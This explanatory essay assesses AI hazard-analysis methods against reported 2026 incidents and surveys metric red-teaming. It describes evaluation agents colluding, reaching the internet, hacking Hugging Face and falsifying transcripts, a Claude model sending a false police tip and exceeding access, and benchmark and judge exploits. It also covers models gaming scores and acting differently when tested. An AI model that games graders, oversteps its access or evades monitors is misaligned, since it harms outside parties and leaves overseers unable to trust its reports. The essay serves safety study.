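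None of the comparisons with STPA weighted its additional findings in this way. Koivisto points out that the method has no built-in way to rank its scenarios, and that their number depends heavily on how far the analyst combines similar causes. The owners of a finished system probably cannot fix everything, and a long unranked list still leaves them with the hardest decision, which is what to fix.

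Williams and Clark report in *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with Systems Theoretic-Informed Fault Trees* that EPRI later concluded from its research that no single existing method covered all the hazards of digital systems in nuclear plants. EPRI and Sandia National Laboratories therefore combined methods by putting the unsafe control actions from STPA into fault trees, which show what combination of events a loss requires.

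Williams and Clark demonstrate the result on a small laboratory rig that circulates water through a cooling tank. The ordinary fault tree for draining the tank had seven basic events, and adding unsafe control actions raised the number to 30. Of the 176 combinations that could drain the tank, only 12 involved hardware failures alone.

The most useful finding from the combined tree was that wrong commands from either the operator's computer or a network switch could drain the tank without any other fault. In the ordinary tree, the tank drained only if two things went wrong. The combined tree also showed that the fan's controller did not affect this hazard, so engineers concerned only with the tank could leave the controller out of further analysis.

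## A hazard analysis of AI developers' internal agents, and the incidents that followed in 2026

None of the accidents that researchers have used to test STPA involved an AI model that chooses its own actions. In June 2026, four researchers published a hazard analysis of companies that use such models internally to write code. Over the next four months, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and that one had sent the police a false tip about a murder. Some of this had happened by June, but neither company made it public until late July. The researchers therefore wrote without hindsight, and the incidents are an unplanned test of their findings.

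Earlier work had shown that STPA could be applied to AI. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried it on a linear regression, a reinforcement learning system and a generative model, and concluded that the main steps carry over with a few adaptations. Showing this is easier than showing that the hazards an analysis lists are the ones that later cause harm.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, started from STAMP, the theory behind STPA that treats accidents as losses of control over a system. They considered how the characteristics of AI could make each part of a simple control system fail, and turned the answers into prompts for analysts. Their worked example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. Their framework has two gaps that turned out to matter in July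 2026. They state that it does not fully address systems with several AI agents, and it also leaves out alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend.

### What developers' published rules leave out

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues analyse a generic AI developer whose engineers use a coding agent, a model that writes code and runs commands on the company's systems. They define loss of control as staff no longer being able to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They assume that the developer already monitors its agents, reviews their code and runs at least some of them in sandboxes, which are environments that limit what an agent can reach. Fillingham also worked on the 2025 study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

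One of the researchers' three methods, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), is for systems that exist only as a written plan. The analyst takes a document describing who is supposed to control what, then checks whether each control loop is complete, whether somebody holds each safety responsibility and whether the controllers coordinate. AI developers publish no such document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from companies' safety frameworks and risk reports and from laws such as California's SB 53. They reduced it to a table of 21 control relationships. Each row lists a controller, its action, the process it controls and the feedback it receives. The researchers wrote "absent" where the sources gave no information.

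They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Public sources give a lot of detail about access controls, sandboxes and monitoring, but much less about who is in charge of them. For four actions, the sources name nobody:

- maintaining the policy on which internal resources the model may use
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model when confidence in it drops
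- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The sources also describe four mechanisms that enforce rules (access control, a list of permitted commands, automated tests of security-related code, and sandboxes) but do not name anyone who writes the rules. Because code reviewers look at one change at a time, a long series of small, reasonable exceptions could give an agent access that nobody would have approved all at once.

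The researchers also report that a senior safety officer may allow temporary internal use of a model before its audit is finished, but they found no counterpart with authority to narrow a model's use. This finding is less clear than the others, because their own table lists the same officer as deciding whether to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The public record does not name anyone who can pause a model that is already running.

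Carlucci and colleagues point out that a company may meet a requirement even if the public record doesn't show it. They made a second pass using outside research, whistleblower accounts and investigative reporting, and marked each requirement as met, violated or unknown. But they don't report how many requirements received each verdict, so a reader can't tell how many of the gaps in the public record they had any evidence for.

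### How oversight could fail

The researchers' STPA control structure has three controllers: the safety team, a software engineer and the coding agent. One of their eight hazards is that the agent works faster than anyone can detect a problem and intervene. OpenAI had described a delay of about 30 minutes between the end of an agent's session and human review. An agent that issues a command every ten seconds would issue about 180 in that time. Because the delay is counted from the end of the session, a harmful command in the first minute of an eight-hour session could go unreviewed for about eight and a half hours.

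The final list has 35 types of loss scenario, condensed from about 250. In one, the safety team sees that it should stop an agent, but the approval process takes too long. In another, each controller assumes another is handling the problem.

The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), looks for trouble that needs no failure at all. The analyst lists the activities in a system and records what each one needs, produces and is limited by. The analyst then connects them wherever the output of one affects another, and asks what happens when several vary at once, each within its acceptable range. In this case the activities included giving the agent tasks, writing code, reviewing it and monitoring the agent. The researchers found four patterns:

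- Safeguards weaken together. Tired of false alarms and under pressure to be productive, people grant exceptions, drop monitoring rules that never catch anything and review more code with the same number of reviewers.
- The company switches to a new model overnight while its monitors are still tuned to the old one.
- Code written by the agent gradually fills the codebase, including the tests and documentation that define what is normal.
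- Reviewers read the agent's explanation alongside its code, so they check that the code does what the agent intended instead of judging it independently.

All four are plausible, but the evidence for them is indirect. FRAM is meant for analysts who can watch people work, and Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents about how the work should go. FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately works against its controls. The researchers warn that other analysts using the same sources could plausibly draw a different control structure and list different hazards. They did not rank their findings because estimating likelihood would require data that only developers have.

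### OpenAI's evaluation agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on a set of cybersecurity tasks, some of which may have been impossible. The company had intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Instead, agents looking for ways to get a passing score set up a message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

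METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack. Between July 8 and July 13, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of over 500 an hour.

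OpenAI had a system for monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, which could have shown what the agents were planning. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this system covered a significant majority of the company's internal coding agents but did not run on these evaluations.

A high coverage figure can hide a gap like this one. In March, OpenAI had reported monitoring about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company monitors 99.9% of a million coding sessions and none of its 250,000 evaluation sessions. Its overall coverage is then about 80%, and the evaluation sessions it misses are where it deliberately switches off safeguards to see what its models can do.

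OpenAI's staff still had several warnings from other sources. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident were unaware of the board's significance |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to an evaluation whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
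| July 5 | An alert followed an outage that the agents' activity had caused | Staff took the affected service offline and fixed the faults they found; evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal credentials | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations, and on July 20 it linked its agents to the break-in |

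Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists OpenAI's ignorance among the main takeaways. But some OpenAI employees had known for weeks that agents were communicating and reaching the internet, and the June responders understood what the message board was for. The people who decided to resume testing in July apparently did not have that information, or did not see why it mattered.

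OpenAI says that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because the company had made the monitor better at detecting this type of behaviour after studying the incident. A page would also have achieved little if the recipient had reached the same conclusion as the on-call staff in June.

The new response rules address that problem more directly. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Previously, someone had to make the case for stopping. The company is also writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

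The dates in the table come from OpenAI alone. METR looked mostly at the agents' behaviour from July 7 to July 13, and did not examine how the company had detected or investigated the incident. The two organisations also give different impressions of how reliable the records are. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI observed attempts to manipulate records of the agents' actions, but reports that none of them affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The accounts may differ because the organisations examined different material, but any developer that relies on transcripts for monitoring would want to know which is right.

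### Claude on other people's systems

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. The missing observation was whether the environment was actually isolated.

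Anthropic found three serious incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, because the company did not know where all the relevant transcripts were. The company came across them in August, while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident that had taken place in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed, which covered about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

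The false police tip came from a more ordinary test. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, so no detective followed it up and nobody at the police department was likely to notice it and complain.

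Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. The company published its account on October 9. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident. The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

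Anthropic had strengthened its monitoring in the meantime. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an action and alerts a human when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access. A tip like this one might not set it off, because the model was supposed to be on the web. The search of 481 million transcripts was also a poor way to find the tip, even if it was among them, because the company was looking for incidents as serious as a break-in, and a false statement typed into a public form is a different kind of harm.

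The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude ran commands on an outside server, reached data it had not been given access to, or got around limits on the tool it used to read web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026), the company attributes most of them to Claude's persistence in working around obstacles instead of stopping when it could not finish a task as given. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

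### How closely the warnings match

A strict comparison of the June analysis with the July incidents has to check whether each finding describes what went wrong and whether it adds anything to what developers had already published. Without these checks, hindsight can easily make the analysis seem more predictive than it was.

| Finding in June | What happened | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody named as able to pause a model | OpenAI's on-call staff let a suspicious run continue, and the company later promised clearer rules on who can stop one | Good |
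| Monitoring may miss some uses of agents entirely | OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not run on the evaluations | Partial |
| A 30-minute delay before human review | Warnings went without an adequate response for weeks, and the police tip went unnoticed for 72 days | Poor |
| An agent blocked by a restriction may find another way | Agents at both companies did so | Good, but already known |
| Nobody named as the author of sandbox and access rules | Test environments were less isolated than both companies believed | Unclear |

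The authority to pause is the best match, though even here the cause is uncertain. OpenAI's staff may have had the authority to stop the run in June but misjudged the danger. If so, naming a responsible person would have helped only if the company had also told that person what should count as dangerous.

Carlucci and colleagues mention that monitoring might not cover some uses of agents. But the account of monitoring they based their analysis on describes the uncovered uses as a small remainder, mostly in bespoke or local setups. They do not suggest that a whole class of high-risk work might be uncovered.

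Of the published warnings, the one about the 30-minute review delay fits the incidents worst, though it looks the most concrete. Cutting OpenAI's review time to one minute would have made no difference to evaluations that the system did not review. The delays that mattered happened after people had seen a signal, or because nobody was looking for one.

In the spring of 2026, developers had documented agents finding ways around restrictions, in the same reports that the researchers used as sources. The researchers sensibly included this behaviour in their analysis, but they did not predict it.

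Several important features of the incidents are missing from the findings. One is that hundreds of agents pooled their discoveries. The researchers' control structure has a single coding agent, with no arrow from one agent to another, so the STPA produced no scenario of this kind. This is surprising, because their background document listed communication between agents as a recognised risk. They left it out somewhere between describing the system and analysing it, perhaps to keep the model simple enough to work with.

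Evaluations can also be a source of danger. The researchers, who studied coding agents, relied on public sources for the assumption that agents under evaluation run in sandboxes without general access to the company's computing clusters. On July 19, agents in an OpenAI evaluation gained administrator access to a research cluster. Leveson's advice to keep checking such assumptions was relevant here, but the researchers treated this one as a fact about the system.

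All six losses in the analysis are also losses to the developer, such as lost intellectual property, revenue or control of the codebase. Hugging Face, the Philadelphia police and the partner whose misunderstanding with Anthropic left a test environment online were all outside the analysis's boundary. The researchers chose this boundary to keep the analysis manageable. If the losses had included harm to people and organisations outside the company, an analyst would have had to ask how the company would learn of it. The police tip shows that there may be nobody outside the company to report such harm.

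The researchers discarded a pattern that may have been closer to the July incident. In that pattern, data left the company through the side effects of an agent's work, which they judged unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. They give it only half a sentence, so we can't tell how similar it was. But the decision shows how much a hazard analysis depends on its description of the existing safeguards, because an analyst who overstates them will rule out real hazards.

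### Why a general warning is weaker than a forecast

A list of 35 broad scenario types is likely to include one that matches any given incident. If each type independently had a 10% chance of loosely fitting the incident, the chance that at least one would fit would be 1 − 0.9³⁵, or about 97%. A reader who checks the list after an incident would therefore nearly always find a scenario that seems to have predicted it.

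Carlucci and colleagues list 11 types of scenario in which a safety team fails to stop an agent that is producing harmful outputs. For example, the team may have too narrow an idea of what counts as a threat, assume that someone else is responsible, or have grown used to false alarms. Any of these might explain the June 27 decision at OpenAI, and an investigator could now find out which one did. But an engineer reading the list in early June would have had 11 possible problems to fix and no reason to start with the one that led to that decision.

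A specific forecast might have read: "By the end of September 2026, agents in a developer's cybersecurity evaluation will break into another company's systems, and that company will detect it first." This could easily have been wrong, and OpenAI could have used it to decide which workloads to monitor first. By contrast, "the agent works faster than its overseers can intervene" has no date, place or threshold.

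This is a demanding standard for an exploratory study by outsiders, who did not claim to be forecasting. But anyone who cites the incidents as confirmation of the analysis is treating it as a forecast, and should also count the misses.

To test how much the matches mean, researchers could mix descriptions of the real 2026 incidents with invented ones of similar length and detail, then ask judges who had not followed the news which of the 35 scenario types fitted each description. If the types fitted the invented incidents about as often as the real ones, the matches would be evidence of little more than broad wording.

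General warnings can still be useful if they lead someone to take a measurement. Carlucci and colleagues recommend that developers report figures such as monitoring coverage and the time between an alert and an intervention. At OpenAI, 22 days passed between the June 27 alert and the day the company began permanently shutting down the evaluations, which had stopped only briefly after the outage. A manager who had asked for the second figure in early July would have learned that an alert was more than a week old and that the agents that triggered it were about to resume work.

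## Red-teaming the metrics: finding bad behaviour that scores well

Carlucci and colleagues want AI developers to report how long they take to act on an alert. A company could improve that figure by responding faster, but also by raising the alarm threshold so that only the most obvious incidents, which staff can settle quickly, trigger an alert. More incidents would then go unnoticed. Metric red-teaming is a deliberate search for cases like this.

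### Three checks on a metric

The tester starts by writing down the metric and the quality it stands for. For a hospital tool that summarises patients' records, the metric might be the share of summaries that doctors sign without editing, and the quality might be that a summary is accurate and leaves out nothing important. The tester then looks for bad summaries that doctors would still sign, and for damage to the summaries that should make doctors edit more but doesn't.

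The do-nothing check scores a system that makes no attempt at the task. Here, such a system might return "Patient stable, continue current treatment" for every patient. If busy doctors sign that 60% of the time, a real tool's score of 75% is only 15 points better than making no attempt.

The damage check scores outputs that the tester has made worse in a known way, for example by deleting one drug allergy from each summary of an old record. Doctors can't easily notice something that isn't there, so M may hardly move. (Testers can also use planted defects to measure how sensitive a whole monitoring suite is.)

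The worst-case question is "What is the worst behaviour that would raise M?" For the hospital tool, one answer is leaving out every finding a doctor might dispute. The question takes only minutes to ask, but the answer is a guess until somebody scores an example of the behaviour with M.

In all three checks, somebody has to establish, without relying on M, that C has got worse. That is easy for the constant sentence and for the allergy that the tester removed. It is much harder when C is "the user is better off", because experts may disagree about what was good for a particular person.

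### Goodhart's law

Metrics need red-teaming because people use their scores to choose and train systems, and by Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable when it is used as a target. For AI metrics, this loss of reliability can be mild or severe.

A mild breakdown needs no cheating. Imagine that a developer tests 100 versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the highest score. Each score is the version's true quality plus an unrelated error, so M = C + E. If C and E are both normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of one point, the winner will score about 3.5 on average. Its expected quality follows from the formula

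expected C = M × variance of C ÷ (variance of C + variance of E)

which gives about 1.8, half the score. The developer has still picked a version well above average, but half of its apparent lead is luck. Testing more versions raises the winning score, and the error in it grows too.

A metric breaks down severely when the search reaches behaviour unlike anything in the data that made the metric look trustworthy. For example, exam marks are a decent guide to knowledge among pupils who sit the exam honestly, but no number of honest pupils' results can show what mark a pupil would get with a stolen answer sheet.

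### A constant reply that beat the best chatbots

Automatic chatbot benchmarks had a record similar to the exam's. AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench use a language model as the judge, and their results correlate closely with human votes, which can take weeks to collect. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) applied the do-nothing check to all three by submitting a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the question.

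| Benchmark | Constant reply | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate) | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The researchers first had ChatGPT write persuasive replies that praised their own accuracy and clarity, but these won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. A tester who stopped there would have concluded that the judge was reliable. The successful reply imitated the layout of the form that the judge fills in, so the judge mixed up the texts it was comparing. A handmade version won 76.8% of comparisons on the same benchmark, and an automated search for extra text raised the win rate further. The search used a different, public set of questions, so keeping a benchmark's own questions secret would not have prevented the attack.

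AlpacaEval's win rate includes a correction for judges' known preference for long answers. The constant reply was short, and the correction raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%, making the metric easier to game.

No ordinary chatbot would produce this reply by accident, and a person who read ten of the 805 outputs would have noticed the problem immediately. The published rankings of honest models may therefore still be right, but the experiment shows that the close match with human votes held only for models that produced real attempts at an answer. This limit matters most to a developer who uses such a judge as a reward in training.

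### Agents that pass by doing nothing

An agent's grader has to check what the agent has changed, such as a file, a booking or a web page, so it can go wrong in more ways. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two requirements. An agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability the task is meant to test, and the grader should pass only successful outcomes. Of the ten popular benchmarks examined, seven broke the first requirement and seven broke the second. Eight had design weaknesses that their developers did not acknowledge.

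τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, has the plainest defect. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks ask for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse, and the grader checks that the bookings are unchanged. An agent that returns empty answers changes nothing, so it passes every one of these tasks. Its score of 38% beat that of an agent based on GPT-4o, which got 35%.

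The defect also makes genuine scores hard to interpret. Out of 100 such tasks, 62 are possible and the other 38 should be refused. An agent that scores 35 may have completed 35 possible tasks and wrongly agreed to every forbidden request, or it may have refused 35 forbidden requests and completed nothing. An airline would want to know which, and reporting the two groups of tasks separately would show it.

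Other flaws arose because graders tested too little or could be tampered with. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, varied the numbers in its test data but not the data's size or layout, so it overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. In SWE-Lancer, agents could overwrite the tests that graded them and score 100% without doing the tasks.

OSWorld, a test of computer use, had the opposite fault. Websites had changed since its release, which broke 13 of the 46 browser-section tasks and lowered a leading agent's score by 28 points. A do-nothing system would not expose this fault, because it fails both broken and working tasks. Testers need a solution that should pass, and Zhu and colleagues recommend supplying an automatic one with each benchmark.

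They turned these lessons into a checklist and tried it on CVE-Bench, which measures how well agents can attack websites. For one type of attack, the grader looked for a particular command in the database log without checking that the command had run. For another, agents passed so consistently in trial runs that the researchers suspected a bug and found a shortcut through the network. The repairs reduced the overestimate of the agents' performance by 33 percentage points, and cybersecurity experts confirmed the result. Few of the studies examined so far find a flaw, repair it and measure the difference.

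### The Berkeley audit

A person with a checklist can review only so many benchmarks. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, by Wang, Li and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley (2026), presents BenchJack, a system that automates the review by directing a coding agent through three stages. The agent first identifies where a grader relies on something the tested model can influence. It then looks for eight classes of flaw derived from past incidents. Finally, it builds an exploit to get the highest possible score without solving any tasks, and runs it through the benchmark's official procedure. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model taking the test.

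This last stage makes the results easy to believe, since a high score with no task solved shows directly that the benchmark can be exploited. BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of ten leading benchmarks and stayed below 90% on the tenth, AgentBench, which mixes different tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a widely cited coding benchmark, the tests ran in an environment that the agent's code could alter, and the grader accepted any results that environment produced.

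Wang and colleagues also report 219 distinct flaws. That number matters less than the ten working exploits, because some of the flaws would do no harm on their own and many affect only one task. A few design faults that affected every task caused most of the damage.

Four benchmarks appear in both this audit and the one by Zhu and colleagues ten months earlier, and comparing the results shows how much an audit can miss. In 2025, the flaws found in WebArena, a test of web browsing, inflated scores by at most 5.2%. In 2026, BenchJack could pass nearly all of its tasks, partly because the agent could access the correct answers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier one is an overestimate of agents' performance and the later one is the share of tasks open to an attack. Still, anyone who read the 5.2% as the size of WebArena's problem would have been badly wrong. Both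 audits also found weak text matching in WebArena's grader, so publishing a defect evidently does not ensure that someone repairs it.

The researchers then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. Nearly all the repairs stopped the original exploit, but when BenchJack attacked the repaired versions, it found new ones. Only four repairs had cut the share of vulnerable tasks by more than half, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable. When the agent and the grader share an environment, a patch can block one exploit, but the agent can still interfere with the grading, so the benchmark needs to be redesigned.

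Repeated rounds of attack and repair worked better on the four benchmarks with sounder designs. Within three rounds, the share of vulnerable tasks fell below 10% on all four, and BenchJack could no longer find any exploits on WebArena or OSWorld. The attacker and the repairer both ran on Claude Code, so they may have overlooked the same flaws. An attacker built on a different model would be a useful further test.

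These audits show what a model could do, and models do some of it unprompted. Wang and colleagues cite METR's finding that two 2025 models, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gamed the scoring in more than 30% of evaluation runs. They also cite IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed it scored 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the project's history, and without them it would have scored about 61%.

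The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a more alarming case, in which it accidentally set up a cybersecurity test that was impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI counts such attempts with a monitor, which it checked against cheating that staff had identified by hand. Because the monitor may miss some cases, AISI presents the counts as lower bounds.

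### Do safety metrics have the same weakness?

Most of these benchmarks measure capability, and a developer might reasonably reply that an inflated score doesn't mean a harm was missed. CVE-Bench's error was even on the cautious side, since it made agents look better at attacking websites than they were. A fault like OSWorld's would be worse in a test of dangerous abilities because it would make a dangerous model look harmless.

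The objection fails for safety judges, which are models that label a chatbot's replies as safe or unsafe. Developers use them to score offline evaluations and to filter or monitor live conversations, so when a judge labels a harmful reply safe, the figures don't count it as harmful. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four judges on 100 replies, half of them harmful. Another model rewrote the replies in different styles, and human annotators confirmed that the correct label stayed the same for almost every reply.

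When harmful replies were written in the style of a story, the judge from the HarmBench benchmark missed 36% of them, up from 12%. Nobody had designed the style to deceive it. If a chatbot produced 100 harmful replies a day, this judge would flag 88 of them. If an update then made the chatbot write those replies as stories, the judge would flag 64, and the developer's dashboard would show a 27% fall in harmful replies even though the true number had not changed.

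Eiras and colleagues also tried to deceive the judges by adding harmless text to the replies without removing anything harmful. WildGuard had been the most accurate of the four judges, missing one harmful reply in 50. With the added text, it missed all 50. A developer who chose a judge only by its accuracy on ordinary replies would have picked WildGuard and not learned of this weakness.

Later work is more encouraging. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, tested eight judges on 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals. They added fixed sentences before or after each reply without changing the reply, so they could treat any change of verdict as the judge's error. They also gave most of the judges the same input three times to measure how often their verdicts changed at random.

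Most judges changed few verdicts, but the older model GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe" when a harmful reply began with a sentence that sounded like a refusal. Chance variation alone changed 0.5%. With the same opening, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.4%. Llama Guard 4, a moderation model, was less affected by that sentence but changed 12.3% of its verdicts when an introduction presented the reply as course material. Another moderation model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, never changed more than 1.2%, which is within its own chance variation.

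Asking a judge several times and taking the majority verdict, a common remedy for noise, only reduced GPT-4o-mini's error rate from 19.9% to 18.2%, because it made mostly the same mistakes each time. A different grading prompt cut the rate to 1.7%. The original prompt had already told the judge to grade content rather than tone and warned it about refusals followed by harmful details. Without a test, whoever wrote it might have assumed these instructions solved the problem. The experiment cost less than $10 in model use, so developers could afford to repeat it whenever they change the judge or their chatbot's style.

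Zhou and colleagues took their harmful replies from attacks on models that are now old, and they tried only a small sample of the sentences a capable model might write. Their results support testing each judge separately but don't justify distrusting safety judges in general.

### When the model suspects a test

All three checks rely on a model behaving in the test as it would in use. If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, its score will overstate how well it behaves in use, even if its test outputs are good and the grader is accurate.

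An example with invented numbers shows how far an evaluation can underestimate misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of tasks when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 90% of evaluation tasks, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.5%. If it suspects one in only 10% of real tasks, the rate in use is 4.5%, nine times higher. Adding more evaluation tasks of the same kind would make the 0.5% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 4.5%.

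In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI lab to see whether they would sabotage safety research. They also examined whether the models could tell an evaluation from real deployment, which affects how informative the sabotage results are. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

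A metric red team can give a model the same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once disguised as ordinary work. If the scores differ, at least one of them will not carry over to real use. Equal scores are harder to interpret, since the model may have suspected that both versions were tests.

### What would raise a thumbs-up rating?

For the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings as a proxy for benefit to the user. Someone who asked what the worst behaviour that raised those ratings would be would probably have put flattery near the top of the list, along with hiding bad news and sounding certain when the evidence is weak. Remembering a user's opinions gives a model more to agree with, and OpenAI has seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly.

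The next step is to estimate how much of a good result flattery could explain. For example, if users approve of 90% of answers that agree with them and 70% of answers that do not, an old version that agrees half the time has an approval rating of 80%. A new version that agrees 60% of the time and is otherwise identical has a rating of 82%. In a large A/B test, that would look like a solid improvement.

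OpenAI could have checked for this by classifying the answers in its A/B test by whether they agreed with the user, then comparing the two versions within each group. In the example, approval is 90% in one group and 70% in the other for both versions, so the gain disappears. The managers would then have had a figure, not just their testers' feeling, to weigh against the favourable rating.

This reconstruction relies less on hindsight than the earlier ones, because the question starts from the rating, which leads directly to what people like to hear.

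This method would not find a harm that no metric responds to. If the update had also made the model recommend one brand of painkiller more often than its rivals, users would have had no reason to rate the answers higher or lower. A tester could ask what would raise or lower each number OpenAI collected and still miss the bias. Coverage audits are meant to find harms of this kind.

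## Coverage audits: comparing lists of risks with what is measured

A coverage audit starts from a list of failure modes instead of the metrics. For each failure mode, the auditor asks which measurement would change if it happened. This can find harms like a chatbot's bias towards one brand of painkiller, which doesn't change any rating.

### Filling in the table

The list of risks can come from a law, a catalogue of incidents or the developer's own rules. Each entry should be specific enough for two people to agree on whether it has happened. For example, the list should include "recommends one brand of painkiller over identical cheaper ones" rather than "commercial bias".

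The auditor then draws a table with the failure modes as rows and the suite's metrics as columns, and marks a cell only if the failure would worsen the metric enough that somebody would act. If a row has no marks, the suite would miss that failure mode.

Audits most easily go wrong in the marking, because a metric's name can suggest that it covers a risk when the failure would not change its score. Suppose the developer tests the chatbot on 2,000 medical questions, some about pain relief. The test would not detect a bias toward one brand of ibuprofen, because other brands contain the same drug and the biased answers are still medically correct. A hasty auditor would nonetheless mark the test as covering the brand failure. To detect the bias, the developer would have to ask the chatbot for a painkiller a few hundred times and count how often it recommends each brand.

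If the auditor is unsure about a cell, they can write some answers that contain the failure and score them. The score may fall, stay the same or rise. A rise is the worst result, because it means the suite gives answers a higher score when they contain the failure.

### OpenAI's rules and its launch checks

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a good list to audit the GPT-4o launch against. The version in force was dated April 11, 13 days before the rollout began, so nobody wrote it with the failure in mind. The table below compares five failures that break its rules with the checks OpenAI described after the rollback. A blank means that no published check covers that failure.

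| Failure | Automated test gets worse | That test can stop a launch | A/B test gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys a user who tells it to ignore the app developer's instructions | Yes | Not stated | |
| Helps a malicious user make a dangerous chemical | Yes | Yes | |
| Gives a wrong answer with confidence | Yes | Usually not | If users notice |
| Guesses which pills a blurry photo shows instead of asking | | | If users notice |
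| Flatters users or agrees with them to please them | | | |

The flattery row is empty. The A/B test doesn't earn a mark because flattery can raise approval.

The table omits expert testing, where a metric's name differs most from what it can detect. OpenAI's testers had internalised the Model Spec, so they nominally covered every rule in it, but an auditor can't assume that their unease would have delayed a launch.

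The Model Spec also described sycophancy precisely enough to test. On factual questions, the substance of an answer should not depend on the user's phrasing. In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that doesn't follow the usual 5-7-5 syllable pattern, and a reply that only praises it breaks the rule. A tester could collect a few hundred pieces of work with one obvious flaw each and count how often the model mentions the flaw.

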